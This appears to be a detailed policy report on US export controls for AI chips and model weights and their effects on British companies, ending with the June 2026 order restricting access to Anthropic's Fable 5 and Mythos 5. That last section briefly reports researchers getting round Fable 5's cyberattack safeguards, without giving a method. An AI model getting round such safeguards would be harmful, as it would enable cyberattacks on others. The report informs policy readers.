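The figure of 3,000 follows from the 7 per cent limit. If the company has 40,000 chips in Wales and *x* in Poland, *x* can be at most 0.07 × (40,000 + *x*), which gives about 3,010. The company would have needed about 133,000 chips elsewhere to put 10,000 in Poland under universal approval. Universal approval therefore suited very large companies, most of them American. A smaller British company that wanted one big foreign site would have done better with national approval, which did not impose the percentage limits.

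The terms for individual licences were less clear. BIS promised to presume approval for any company with its headquarters in a favoured country, which would have covered a British company building in Poland. But BIS also planned to count all the chips it licensed for each country, so the company's chips might have used up part of Poland's allocation.

Both kinds of approval came with heavy security requirements. An approved company would have needed guards or intrusion detection around the clock, checks on staff with past jobs in China, yearly outside audits against an American government standard, and a supply chain free of advanced Chinese chips. It would also have had to report its chip holdings to BIS twice a year. It could not have trained a leading closed model in a middle-group country without further permission, even for its own use.

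### The first control on model weights

The rule's control on model weights, entry 4E091, applied to closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights. It covered those that had taken 10^26 or more computational operations to train. In practice, an H100 might achieve 40 per cent of its rated speed of 990 trillion operations a second. A cluster of 50,000 would then reach 10^26 operations in 58 days:

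10^26 ÷ (50,000 × 990 × 10^12 × 0.4) ≈ 5 million seconds

BIS based the threshold on training computation because research had shown that models generally become more capable when developers use more of it. It set the threshold at 10^26 operations because models trained with less computation were already stored around the world and available from foreign developers. BIS expected the next generation of models to make it considerably easier to build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. A single theft of a model's weights could do permanent damage, since anyone who had the weights could copy them and remove the safeguards.

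BIS exempted published weights because it judged that their benefits to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks for the time being. It also exempted any closed model less capable than the best published one, since nobody would have a reason to steal it. The rule restricted only who could hold a controlled model's weights, so people outside the embargoed countries could still use the model over the internet.

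Companies from favoured countries could receive controlled weights without a licence and store them anywhere outside the embargoed group, if the facility met security requirements. For example, the storage devices could not hold any other organisation's data, and the company had to limit how fast information could leave them. BIS also waived the deemed export rule for these companies' regular employees, so an American developer could have given a foreign engineer on its permanent staff access to the weights without a licence.

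A new foreign direct product rule extended the control to models from other countries. If a British developer had trained a closed model above the threshold on Nvidia chips in Bristol, the use of those chips would have brought its weights under American law. British law generally allows a developer to send such weights to a customer in India without a licence, but the rule would have required an American licence, and BIS would have reviewed the application with a presumption of denial.

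### What the threshold would have missed in 2026

Less than two years later, the threshold would have missed many of the models it was meant to catch. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), quotes the article as saying that many of the models used "considerably less", and notes that the count of operations includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and follow instructions.

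Kaplan's statement covers most but not all of the models, and a reply to the post pointed out that Anthropic's largest ones may well have used more. A control like 4E091 might therefore have covered a company's most capable model but missed several others that were nearly as capable. Someone using a model for a cyberattack does not necessarily need the best one.

The weakness comes from using computation as a proxy for capability. As developers find more efficient methods, they need less computation to reach the same capability. If the amount needed fell by two-thirds each year, a model that took 10^26 operations in January 2025 would take about 10^25 two years later, well below the threshold. The rule's only automatic adjustment was to exempt more models as published ones improved. To catch more efficient models, BIS would have had to lower the threshold and then decide whether to control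 older, weaker models trained with the same amount of computation.

BIS knew that computation was an imperfect measure and promised to consider better ones. Kaplan discusses one candidate, pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. It tracks ability more directly than computation, but it leaves out what the model learns from reinforcement learning. Regulators could also test the finished model, but they would need access to it and would have to agree on which abilities are dangerous.

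Efficient training also weakens the case for the chip allocations, because BIS based them on the cluster sizes it expected leading models to need. If those models can be trained on smaller clusters, a country or company within its allocation might be less than a year behind. Chip limits would still have had some effect, since companies also need chips to run experiments and serve customers. Kaplan considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. His figures are therefore stronger evidence against a fixed threshold for weights than against controls on chips.

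### How Britain got its place

BIS said that a country qualified for favoured status if its government had measures against the diversion of advanced technology and it had an "ecosystem" in which companies would use advanced AI to further security interests shared with the United States. BIS did not publish an assessment of each country. Britain was a strong candidate on both criteria because it had its own control on AI chips since April 2024, a large AI research sector and close intelligence ties with Washington.

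The rule describes a year of discussions among American departments and intelligence agencies but mentions no consultation with Britain or any other ally. British officials may have discussed it privately, since the Atlantic Declaration had promised bilateral consultations on such matters. Nothing in the rule suggests that Britain negotiated its terms, and Britain did not have to give Washington any new commitment to get them. Foreign governments could comment until 15 May, the same day companies had to start complying.

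The Biden administration indicated that it had consulted the incoming Trump administration, according to Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). In February, the firm thought the rule had bipartisan support, which shows how hard it was for companies or Britain to predict how long the rule would last.

### Seventeen EU members in the middle group

Ten EU members were on the favoured list and 17 were not, including Poland, Portugal, Austria, Greece and the Baltic states. Six weeks earlier, BIS had exempted most EU members, including Bulgaria, from its new rules on chipmaking equipment. Poland belonged to the main export control regimes and hosted American troops, yet it was in the same group as countries with much weaker controls. The second criterion may explain some of these choices, because it favoured countries with a substantial AI or chip industry,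 such as Taiwan, which does not belong to Wassenaar.

The European Commission objected the same day. Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president for technology, and Maroš Šefčovič, the trade commissioner, said they were concerned about the restrictions on some member states. They argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and that selling it chips without limits was in America's interest. The Polish government also protested.

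The division was awkward for the EU because goods normally move freely between its members. Under American law, moving chips from Germany to Poland is a re-export, and the new rule could have required a licence for it. A month before the rule, the EU had chosen seven sites for publicly funded AI computing centres, including one in Greece and one in Luxembourg, which the rule placed in the middle group. These centres were small enough to fit within the national allocations, so the immediate problem was paperwork and status more than a shortage of chips. The limits would have mattered more to a country that hoped to attract a very large private data centre.

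### The withdrawal in May 2025

American companies disliked the rule too. Nvidia and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, criticised it on the day of its release, according to Silicon Republic's *US announces new export rule to curb misuse of AI chips* (2025). TechRound's *US Scraps Biden Rule That Limited AI Chip Exports* reported that chip designers and cloud companies then lobbied against it for months, warning that customers who had to wait for American licences would turn to Chinese suppliers.

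When BIS announced the withdrawal, it said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of BIS, promised a strategy that would share American AI with trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries.

The diplomatic complaint was well founded, as the European reaction had shown, but BIS could have resolved much of it by adding countries to the favoured list. The argument about Chinese suppliers was weaker in the short term. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, could not make enough even for customers in China, so few buyers elsewhere could have switched in 2025. The argument was stronger as a prediction about the following decade. Neither argument addressed the original concern about Chinese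 companies obtaining chips through third countries, and in November 2026 BIS returned to licensing for some of those countries, including Malaysia and Singapore.

BIS did not repeal the rule immediately. It told its enforcement staff not to apply it and promised a formal notice and a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations, *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740*, still listed Britain and the other favoured countries when checked on 28 July. Companies thus had an official promise not to enforce the rule, but the regulations still required licences, and this confusion lasted into 2026.

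*The US AI Diffusion Rule*, an explainer from the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, set out three options for what could follow the rule: no new global system, a revised system based on risk, or a strict rule for all countries, with exemptions that each would negotiate individually. The administration at first chose to negotiate without a new global rule. Total Telecom's *US rescinds AI chip export controls* reported that the Commerce Department would make deals country by country.

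### The agreement with the United Arab Emirates

The first big deal came within days, on 15 May 2025, when the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced an AI partnership during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi. They also announced plans for a data-centre campus that would eventually use five gigawatts of power, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. G42, an Emirati technology group with close ties to the ruling family, would build the campus, and American companies would operate much of the computing.

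The United States had leverage because the UAE had needed licences for advanced chips since October 2023 and still needed them after the Diffusion Rule was withdrawn. In return for better access, the UAE promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE, and to align its security rules more closely with American ones to prevent chips from being diverted. G42 had already begun cutting ties with Chinese suppliers such as Huawei before Microsoft invested in it in 2024.

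Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies operating there. Even if each chip were only as powerful as an H100, that would be ten times as many in one year as the Diffusion Rule's national allocation would have allowed over three. The actual difference is smaller, because the rule would also have let approved companies exceed the national allocation. But the UAE no longer faced a published ceiling, and its access now depended on individual licences and its relations with the White House.

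Those licences took longer than the announcement suggested. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, subject to security and reporting conditions. Based on Nvidia's published speeds, their combined TPP would be at least 1.2 billion, more than the old national allocation but far less than the reported agreement.

In July 2025 the administration added a general programme to promote American AI abroad. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025), the Commerce Department would support packages of chips, data systems, models and applications for "allies and partners worldwide". The packages still had to comply with export controls, so the programme did not replace licences.

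Supporters of the deals argue that Washington can obtain investment and security promises suited to each country, and that Gulf states with money and energy will build data centres with or without American chips. Critics worry that chips will be diverted to China and that so much computing power will sit in an authoritarian state. Congress and other allies also find it harder to check the terms because most are unpublished. The security case depends largely on whether American companies keep physical and technical control of the chips, which is easier to verify in a few large campuses than in many small ones.

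### What changed for Britain

Britain's basic access to chips stayed the same, because British buyers did not need an American licence either before January 2025 or after the rule's withdrawal. Britain did lose an advantage over other countries. Under the rule, a company choosing between London and Warsaw for a large data centre would have found it easier to obtain chips for London. The loss is hard to measure but was probably modest, because Britain's expensive electricity and slow grid connections would have offset some of the advantage, and American companies would still have had to keep half their computing in the United States.

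British cloud companies also lost the chance of universal approval, which would have let them build in many countries under a single authorisation. But they avoided limits on where they could put their chips and having to promise not to train leading models for customers from most of the world. British AI developers avoided an American licence requirement for their own most advanced model weights. For companies operating mainly in Britain, these freedoms probably mattered more than the favoured status.

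The shift to bilateral deals benefited Britain little, because it already had the access to chips that the UAE was bargaining for. A British company that wanted to build in Abu Dhabi still needed an American licence for its chips, as it had before the rule.

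## The 2026 chip rules: H200 sales to China and the November limits on data centres

In January 2026 the United States made it easier for American companies to sell Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, to customers in China. In November it made it harder for Chinese companies to rent such chips in other countries. The January rule hardly affects British companies, but the November rule applies to data centres everywhere, so a British operator with a large Chinese-owned customer may need an American licence to keep serving it.

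### From the H20 to the H200

After BIS tightened its chip controls in October 2023, Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just outside them. A data-centre chip with the H20's performance density needed a licence if its total processing performance (TPP) reached 2,400, and the H20's TPP was 2,368 (148 trillion 16-bit operations a second × 16). The H20 was slow at arithmetic, which limited its value for training large models, but it could read 4,000 gigabytes a second from its memory, more than the H100. Memory speed matters for running a model because the chip has to read the weights again each time it produces another word or part of a word.

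On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to send China the H20, or any chip that matched the H20's memory or data-transfer speeds. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for stock and orders it could no longer use. In July the administration said it would grant licences after all. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, argued that Chinese developers should stay dependent on American technology, and that the H20 was far from Nvidia's best product. In August Nvidia and its American rival AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from licensed chip sales to China. Few sales followed, because the Chinese authorities questioned the H20's security and discouraged companies from buying it.

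In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the much faster H200 to approved customers in China, and that the United States would take 25 per cent.

### What the January rule allows

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the announcement into effect on 15 January. Officials had presumed they would refuse licences to send such chips to China. They now review applications case by case if the chip has a TPP under 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second. BIS gave the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples, and the manufacturers' published speeds show how close each chip comes to the limits:

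| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes a second) | Within both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | about 2,400 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The H200 reaches about three-quarters of each limit. AMD's MI325X is within 1 per cent of the TPP limit, so BIS probably set that limit to allow it while excluding Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200. The H200 does nearly seven times as much arithmetic as the H20, but its memory is only a fifth faster. The H200 therefore improves China's ability to train models much more than its ability to run them.

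An applicant must also show that the sale will not delay any American customer's order or use factory capacity that would otherwise make chips for American customers. The chip must have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, so Nvidia cannot use this route to sell another chip designed specially for China.

The volume limit is set separately for each product. The total computing power shipped to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received in that product since it first went on sale. If American customers had received a million H200s, for example, Nvidia could send up to 500,000 to China. Those chips would have a combined TPP of about 7.9 billion, ten times the three-year allocation that the AI Diffusion Rule would have given a country such as Poland. American purchases of newer chips do not count towards the H200 limit, so it stops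 rising once American customers switch to Blackwell.

An independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must confirm the chips' specifications in that country before each shipment leaves. It can test a sample of its choosing from each batch. The laboratory must have no financial stake in the buyer or the seller, and BIS can withdraw its approval of the laboratory at any time.

The buyer must explain how it checks its customers and protects the building. Military users and companies on the Entity List may not receive the chips or remote access to them. If the buyer rents out computing power, the application must name any intended remote customers from China, Russia and six other places. The buyer must not give an undisclosed user the weights of models trained on the chips without BIS's permission. BIS expected only about 100 more licence applications a year, though a single application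 can cover many chips.

BIS relaxed its policy only for chips exported from the United States to users in China or Macau. It still presumes refusal for H200s re-exported to China from other countries, so British dealers gain nothing. It also presumes refusal when a Chinese company wants H200s for a site outside China, such as a data centre in London.

### The 25 per cent tariff

The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act forbids the government from charging to consider a licence application. The administration avoided an outright export charge by taking its 25 per cent as an import tariff. President Trump imposed the tariff on 14 January under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which allows tariffs on national security grounds.

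The tariff covered chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and a memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes a second, which included the H200. A second pair of ranges covered the MI325X. Chips for American data centres and several other domestic uses were exempt, so the tariff fell mainly on chips that entered the United States and then left.

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and Nvidia would normally have no reason to ship one to China through the United States. Under the January rule, however, BIS will consider only exports from the United States, and the laboratory must do its testing there. Each chip therefore enters the United States on its way to China and incurs the tariff. On a chip with a declared value of $30,000, the charge would be $7,500.

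A court could still decide that the tariff is in effect an export tax, because most chips that stay in the United States are exempt. The arrangement also gives the government a financial interest in approving sales that its officials are supposed to judge on security grounds. British licensing has no equivalent to this tariff or to the earlier promise of 15 per cent of H20 revenue.

### Arguments over selling the H200

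BIS argued that the new policy would secure the national security benefits of American leadership in AI. Supporters add that Chinese companies will buy from Huawei if they cannot buy from Nvidia, and that Huawei will spend the revenue on developing better chips. Chinese developers who keep writing software for Nvidia's chips will also find it harder to switch later. The H200 was already a generation behind the chips that American companies were installing.

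Opponents reply that China's main problem is the number of chips it can make. Huawei's Ascend 910C reportedly performs about 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second, a TPP of about 12,500, not far behind the H200. But Huawei has struggled to produce enough of them, partly because it lacks high-bandwidth memory. Each H200 comes with 141 gigabytes of that memory, which BIS has controlled as a separate product since December 2024. In the short term, Chinese developers would probably use American chips in addition to everything Huawei could make, so H200 sales would reduce Huawei's revenue only slightly.

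The argument for selling is stronger if Huawei is about to overcome its production problems, because H200s would then displace Chinese chips. If the shortage lasts for years, the sales give Chinese developers computing power they could not get otherwise. The volume limit does not resolve this disagreement, because a third of all H200s sold in the two countries could still go to China.

Beijing also decides whether the chips can be imported, and it was slow to allow them. Nvidia said in February 2026 that Washington had approved small quantities for Chinese customers but it had not yet earned any revenue from them.

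The rule does not mention consulting allies, though BIS may have done so privately. The decision put allies in an awkward position. The Dutch and Japanese governments had restricted their companies' sales of chipmaking equipment to China at Washington's request, and three months after the rule, members of Congress introduced the MATCH Act to make them restrict more. Meanwhile, American companies could apply to sell China finished chips that had been off limits since 2022. Supporters of both policies can reply that a machine lets China make chips for many years, while a chip eventually wears out or becomes obsolete. The distinction is reasonable, but it leaves Dutch and Japanese companies with most of the lost sales.

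### Chinese-owned companies outside China

Chinese companies can also use advanced chips outside China, by buying them for an overseas subsidiary or renting them. BIS had required a licence for sales to such subsidiaries since 17 November 2023, but the withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule made companies unsure whether the requirement still applied.

The confusion arose because the Diffusion Rule had moved this older requirement into its new worldwide licensing system. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the new system, companies could argue that the older requirement had lapsed too. BIS (2026) rejected this argument in guidance issued on 31 May 2026. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the requirement covers subsidiaries of companies based in Macau or Country Group D:5,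 which includes China, wherever those subsidiaries operate.

Until further notice, the guidance let "bona fide operators of data centers" that otherwise complied with the rules keep using and servicing chips they already had. As the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) pointed out, BIS did not define the term. An operator that had supplied a Chinese-owned company in good faith could not be sure it qualified.

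In September 2025, BIS had also tried to extend Entity List restrictions to any company owned 50 per cent or more, directly or indirectly, by companies on the list. Previously, the restrictions had applied only to the companies named, and BIS had treated a separate subsidiary as a warning sign. Under the new affiliates rule, if one listed company owned 30 per cent of a British firm and another owned 25 per cent, the restrictions would cover the firm because the combined stake was 55 per cent.

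The rule affected Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a factory near Manchester, because its Chinese owner, Wingtech, was on the Entity List. Dutch court papers later showed that American officials had told the Dutch government in June 2025 that Nexperia would probably need to replace its Chinese chief executive to win an exemption. The Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia the day after the rule took effect, citing poor management and the risk of losing technology. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and carmakers in several countries ran short of parts. The Dutch government had to deal with most of the consequences, despite its earlier talks with American officials.

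After Presidents Trump and Xi reached a trade truce in October 2025, BIS suspended the affiliates rule from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026. The rule would return the next day unless BIS acted again. A British company dealing with a customer that a listed firm partly owns therefore has to check whether the rule is in force on the day of the transaction.

### The rule on remote access

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips for an office in London could usually rent them from a British data centre. BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network was not subject to its regulations, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The gap mattered more as Chinese developers began renting large clusters abroad, partly because these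 could include Blackwell chips that nobody could sell to China.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed much of the gap. BIS released the rule for public inspection on 16 November, and it took effect on 19 November. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre "wherever located", including in Britain, if it knows the centre will provide a significant amount of computing to companies from Macau or Country Group D:5.

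BIS controls the supply of a chip and any later change in how the owner uses it, without declaring that renting out a chip is an export. The American regulations already define a "transfer (in-country)" to include a change of end use within a foreign country. If a data centre in Wales buys chips for British customers and later rents a large number to a Chinese company, the operator therefore needs an American licence for that change, even though the chips stay where they are. This reasoning is open to challenge, and Morrison Foerster described some of BIS's statements about the legality of past arrangements as "contestable".

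"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. Dividing by the score of each chip gives the approximate number that reaches the threshold:

| Chip | TPP of one chip | Number needed to reach 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | 2,400 |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | about 15,800 | 760 |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | 330 |

The Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol has about seven times as much computing power as the threshold. A customer with 760 H200s could still do serious work. If the chips achieved 40 per cent of their rated speed, they would perform about 10^25 operations in a year:

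760 × 990 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 9.5 × 10^24

A total of 10^25 operations is a tenth of the training computation at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights, but developers could do much more with that amount in late 2026 than two years earlier. A determined customer might also rent slightly fewer than 760 chips from each of several unconnected operators. BIS would then depend on those operators, or on intelligence, to notice the pattern.

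The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which suggest products to shoppers or posts to social media users. A Chinese-owned shopping company could therefore rent a large cluster in Britain to run its recommendations, but would come under the control if it used the cluster to train a language model. BIS considers recommender systems less of a threat to national security. An operator may find it hard to tell which use a customer is making of the cluster, since the same chips can do both and customers often want to keep their work confidential.

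Above the threshold, officials consider licence applications case by case. This makes the November rule more consistent with the January one than it first appears. In January, Washington let Chinese companies apply for older chips under conditions it could check, and in November it required permission for large-scale use of older and newer chips abroad. The H200 is no longer among America's most advanced chips, so Representative John Moolenaar could welcome the rule by saying that those chips were "simply not for sale" to China, as quoted in Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), a statement from the House committee he chairs.

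BIS treats Chinese companies outside China inconsistently. It presumes refusal if such a company wants to own even one H200 in London, but it will consider a British operator's application to rent a thousand of them to the same company.

### What a British data centre operator must check

A British-owned company might run 5,000 H200s near London and rent 900 of them to the British subsidiary of a Chinese technology group. The company would now have to find out who ultimately owns the customer, how much computing power the customer uses and what it uses that power for.

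The rule still covers a customer registered in Britain if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, which for this purpose includes Hong Kong. BIS expects operators to investigate direct and indirect ownership and control. The British company register is a starting point, because it generally names anyone holding more than a quarter of a company's shares or votes, but the operator may have to follow the chain of ownership through several countries. A company that began in Beijing and moved its head office to London would be harder to assess. It would fall outside the rule if the move was genuine and it had no Chinese parent, and the operator would need evidence of both.

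The 900 chips amount to about 14.2 million TPP, which is over the threshold. Splitting them between two sites would not necessarily bring the total under it, because according to Morrison Foerster, BIS counts data centres that share resources and workloads as a single system. A cautious operator would also add up the chips used by all its customers from the embargoed countries, because the rule refers to aggregate computing power.

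The rule covers indirect access, so the operator must check who will use the chips as well as who signs the contract. If a British reseller rents the 900 chips and passes them on to a Chinese developer, the operator may need a licence. Under American export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so the operator cannot protect itself by choosing not to ask. It also has to repeat its checks during the contract, because a customer that starts with 500 H200s and later rents another 400 will cross the threshold even if no new hardware arrives in Britain.

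The American requirements for a Chinese-owned company vary with the arrangement:

| What the Chinese-owned company wants | American licence | How officials review it |
|---|---|---|
| To buy H200s for its own use in Britain | Needed for any number | Refusal presumed |
| To rent 500 H200s in Britain | Not needed under the November rule | – |
| To rent 900 in Britain to train a language model | Needed | Case by case |
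| To rent 900 in Britain for a commercial recommender system | Not needed under the November rule | – |
| To import H200s from the United States for its parent in Shanghai | Needed | Case by case, if the January conditions are met |

An operator that buys new chips specifically for one Chinese-owned customer takes an additional risk. The older requirement, which BIS confirmed in May, applies to chips that are "for" such a company and has no minimum quantity. If BIS decided that the operator was buying on the customer's behalf, it could presume refusal of a licence even for fewer than 760 chips.

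Operators that already provided this much computing before the rule appeared must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". BIS also has 90 days to decide an application, not counting permitted delays, so an operator that applies late may not have an answer in time. The threat is serious for a British cloud company because it cannot replace or expand its equipment without American-controlled chips.

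The Export Control Joint Unit can advise on British rules but cannot grant this permission, so the operator has to apply to the US government. The operator's chip suppliers will probably also ask for written assurances about its customers, because the suppliers need a licence themselves if they know the chips will serve a controlled use.

### New licences for five countries

The same rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a higher risk that buyers there will pass them on. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that BIS did not publish evidence for each country. An American investigation into Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, had already drawn attention to the region. Megaspeed denies helping customers evade chip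 controls, and BIS did not name the case as the reason for the rule.

Britain's standing as an ally protects chip deliveries to Britain, but it does not give British companies the same treatment as American ones elsewhere. Because of the exemption for companies with American headquarters, a British cloud company that wants to build in Malaysia needs a licence for its chips, while for Microsoft or Amazon the exporter only has to report the shipments. The AI Diffusion Rule would have treated the two more equally, since both British and American companies could have applied for approval to build around the world.

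The November rule also formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. It kept the foreign direct product rule's worldwide reach for advanced chips, so the United States retained jurisdiction over chips made in Taiwan even where it no longer required a licence.

The tighter presumption about chips from foundries mainly affects designers from places where advanced chips can't be exported without a licence. A British-owned designer working in Britain should therefore have more ways to rebut it than one with a parent company in China or Singapore.

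Malaysia's response suggests its government did not have the details in advance. Johari Abdul Ghani, the trade minister, said on 18 November that data centres should comply with the rule, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). But he was still asking Washington about licences and services to third parties. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reported that his ministry would inform all 117 approved data centre projects once it officially received the requirements. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021.

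Two weeks later, Malaysia asked the United States for a list of the companies importing advanced Nvidia chips so that it could help stop the chips from being sent on to other countries, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026). The request shows a weakness in Washington's approach, because Malaysian officials can more easily inspect a local warehouse, but American authorities and suppliers may know more about who ordered the chips.

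Anwar Ibrahim, the Malaysian prime minister, told parliament on 1 December that he had raised his concerns with President Trump at a summit in Manila. He said he would accept American conditions on American companies in Malaysia, but not limits that stopped Chinese or other foreign companies from investing and making chips there, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). The condition he described would allow American companies to export the chips they made in Malaysia only to the United States. This differs from a licence requirement for chips arriving in Malaysia, so he may have been referring to a wider trade negotiation.

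### Who wrote the rule, and how allies can respond

BIS skipped the usual comment period before the rule took effect. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reported that BIS relied on the Export Control Reform Act to do so. The Act exempts export control rules from the ordinary requirements to publish a proposal, invite comments and delay the start, so BIS did not have to prove that there was an emergency. Security agencies also have a practical reason to skip a long consultation, since it would give buyers time to stockpile chips. Comments on the rule are open until 19 January 2027, two months after it took effect.

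Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the text instead of BIS. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." This makes it harder for an ally to know whom to approach. British export control officials normally deal with BIS and the State Department, but neither appears to have been in charge.

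The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the five after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, so the State Department, where a country's diplomats are likely to have the most contacts, may not be part of the decision. BIS also said it would watch for governments that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the American system. This warning was not limited to the five countries, so although Britain is unlikely to be a target, it has a reason to make sure its data centres carry out their checks properly.

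### Bills on chip location and remote access

Two bills in Congress would take these controls further. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips to be able to confirm their location, and exporters to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted. One way to check a chip's location is to time how long it takes to answer a trusted server. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be no more than about 1,000 kilometres away. This check could reveal that a chip had been moved from Malaysia to China, but not that a Chinese customer was using it remotely. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would address remote use by giving the Commerce Department explicit power to control remote access to restricted technology. The November rule depends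 on treating a new use of a chip as a transfer, so such a law would make the rule harder to challenge in court. The law could also let BIS regulate the rental itself, including rentals from data centres in Britain.

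## The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before letting any foreigner use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, its two newest AI models. The order covered Britain on the same terms as China. Anthropic had no quick way to tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department withdrew the order on 30 June, after Anthropic had strengthened Fable's safeguards. The US government had never before used export controls to stop people using an AI model.

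### The release and the shutdown

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It gave access only to Project Glasswing, a group of companies and agencies that use the model to repair their own systems. On 9 June it released two versions of a newer model, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

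According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. Officials then learned of a report in which researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had got round some of the safeguards. A letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, reached Anthropic at 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June (10.21 p.m. in London). Anthropic complained the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the letter gave no details of the government's concern.

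Anthropic now needed a licence to supply either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement therefore depended on both place and nationality. It covered an American using Fable in London, a British researcher using it in California (unless the researcher was a permanent resident of the United States), and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could lawfully have kept serving Americans in the United States, but it could not reliably check users' nationality as they logged in.

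The two sides disagreed about how serious the weakness was, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both versions. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused because it "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. It later reported that every model it had tested, including one of its own small, older models, could match the most serious result in Amazon's report.

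The government's existing dispute with Anthropic also raised doubts about its motives. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after tense talks over the use of its AI in warfare, and Anthropic had sued. Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. But two weeks after the order, the administration asked OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to hold back its next model, so hostility to Anthropic cannot be the whole explanation.

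### The terms on which access returned

Lutnick first relaxed the order on 26 June. In a second letter, he removed the licence requirement for supplying Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex and to their foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic could therefore give a whole organisation access without checking each employee's nationality. The letter also let Anthropic's foreign staff work on Mythos 5 again. Anthropic described the approved users as US organisations, so British companies doing the same work remained excluded, although British employees of the approved organisations could use the model.

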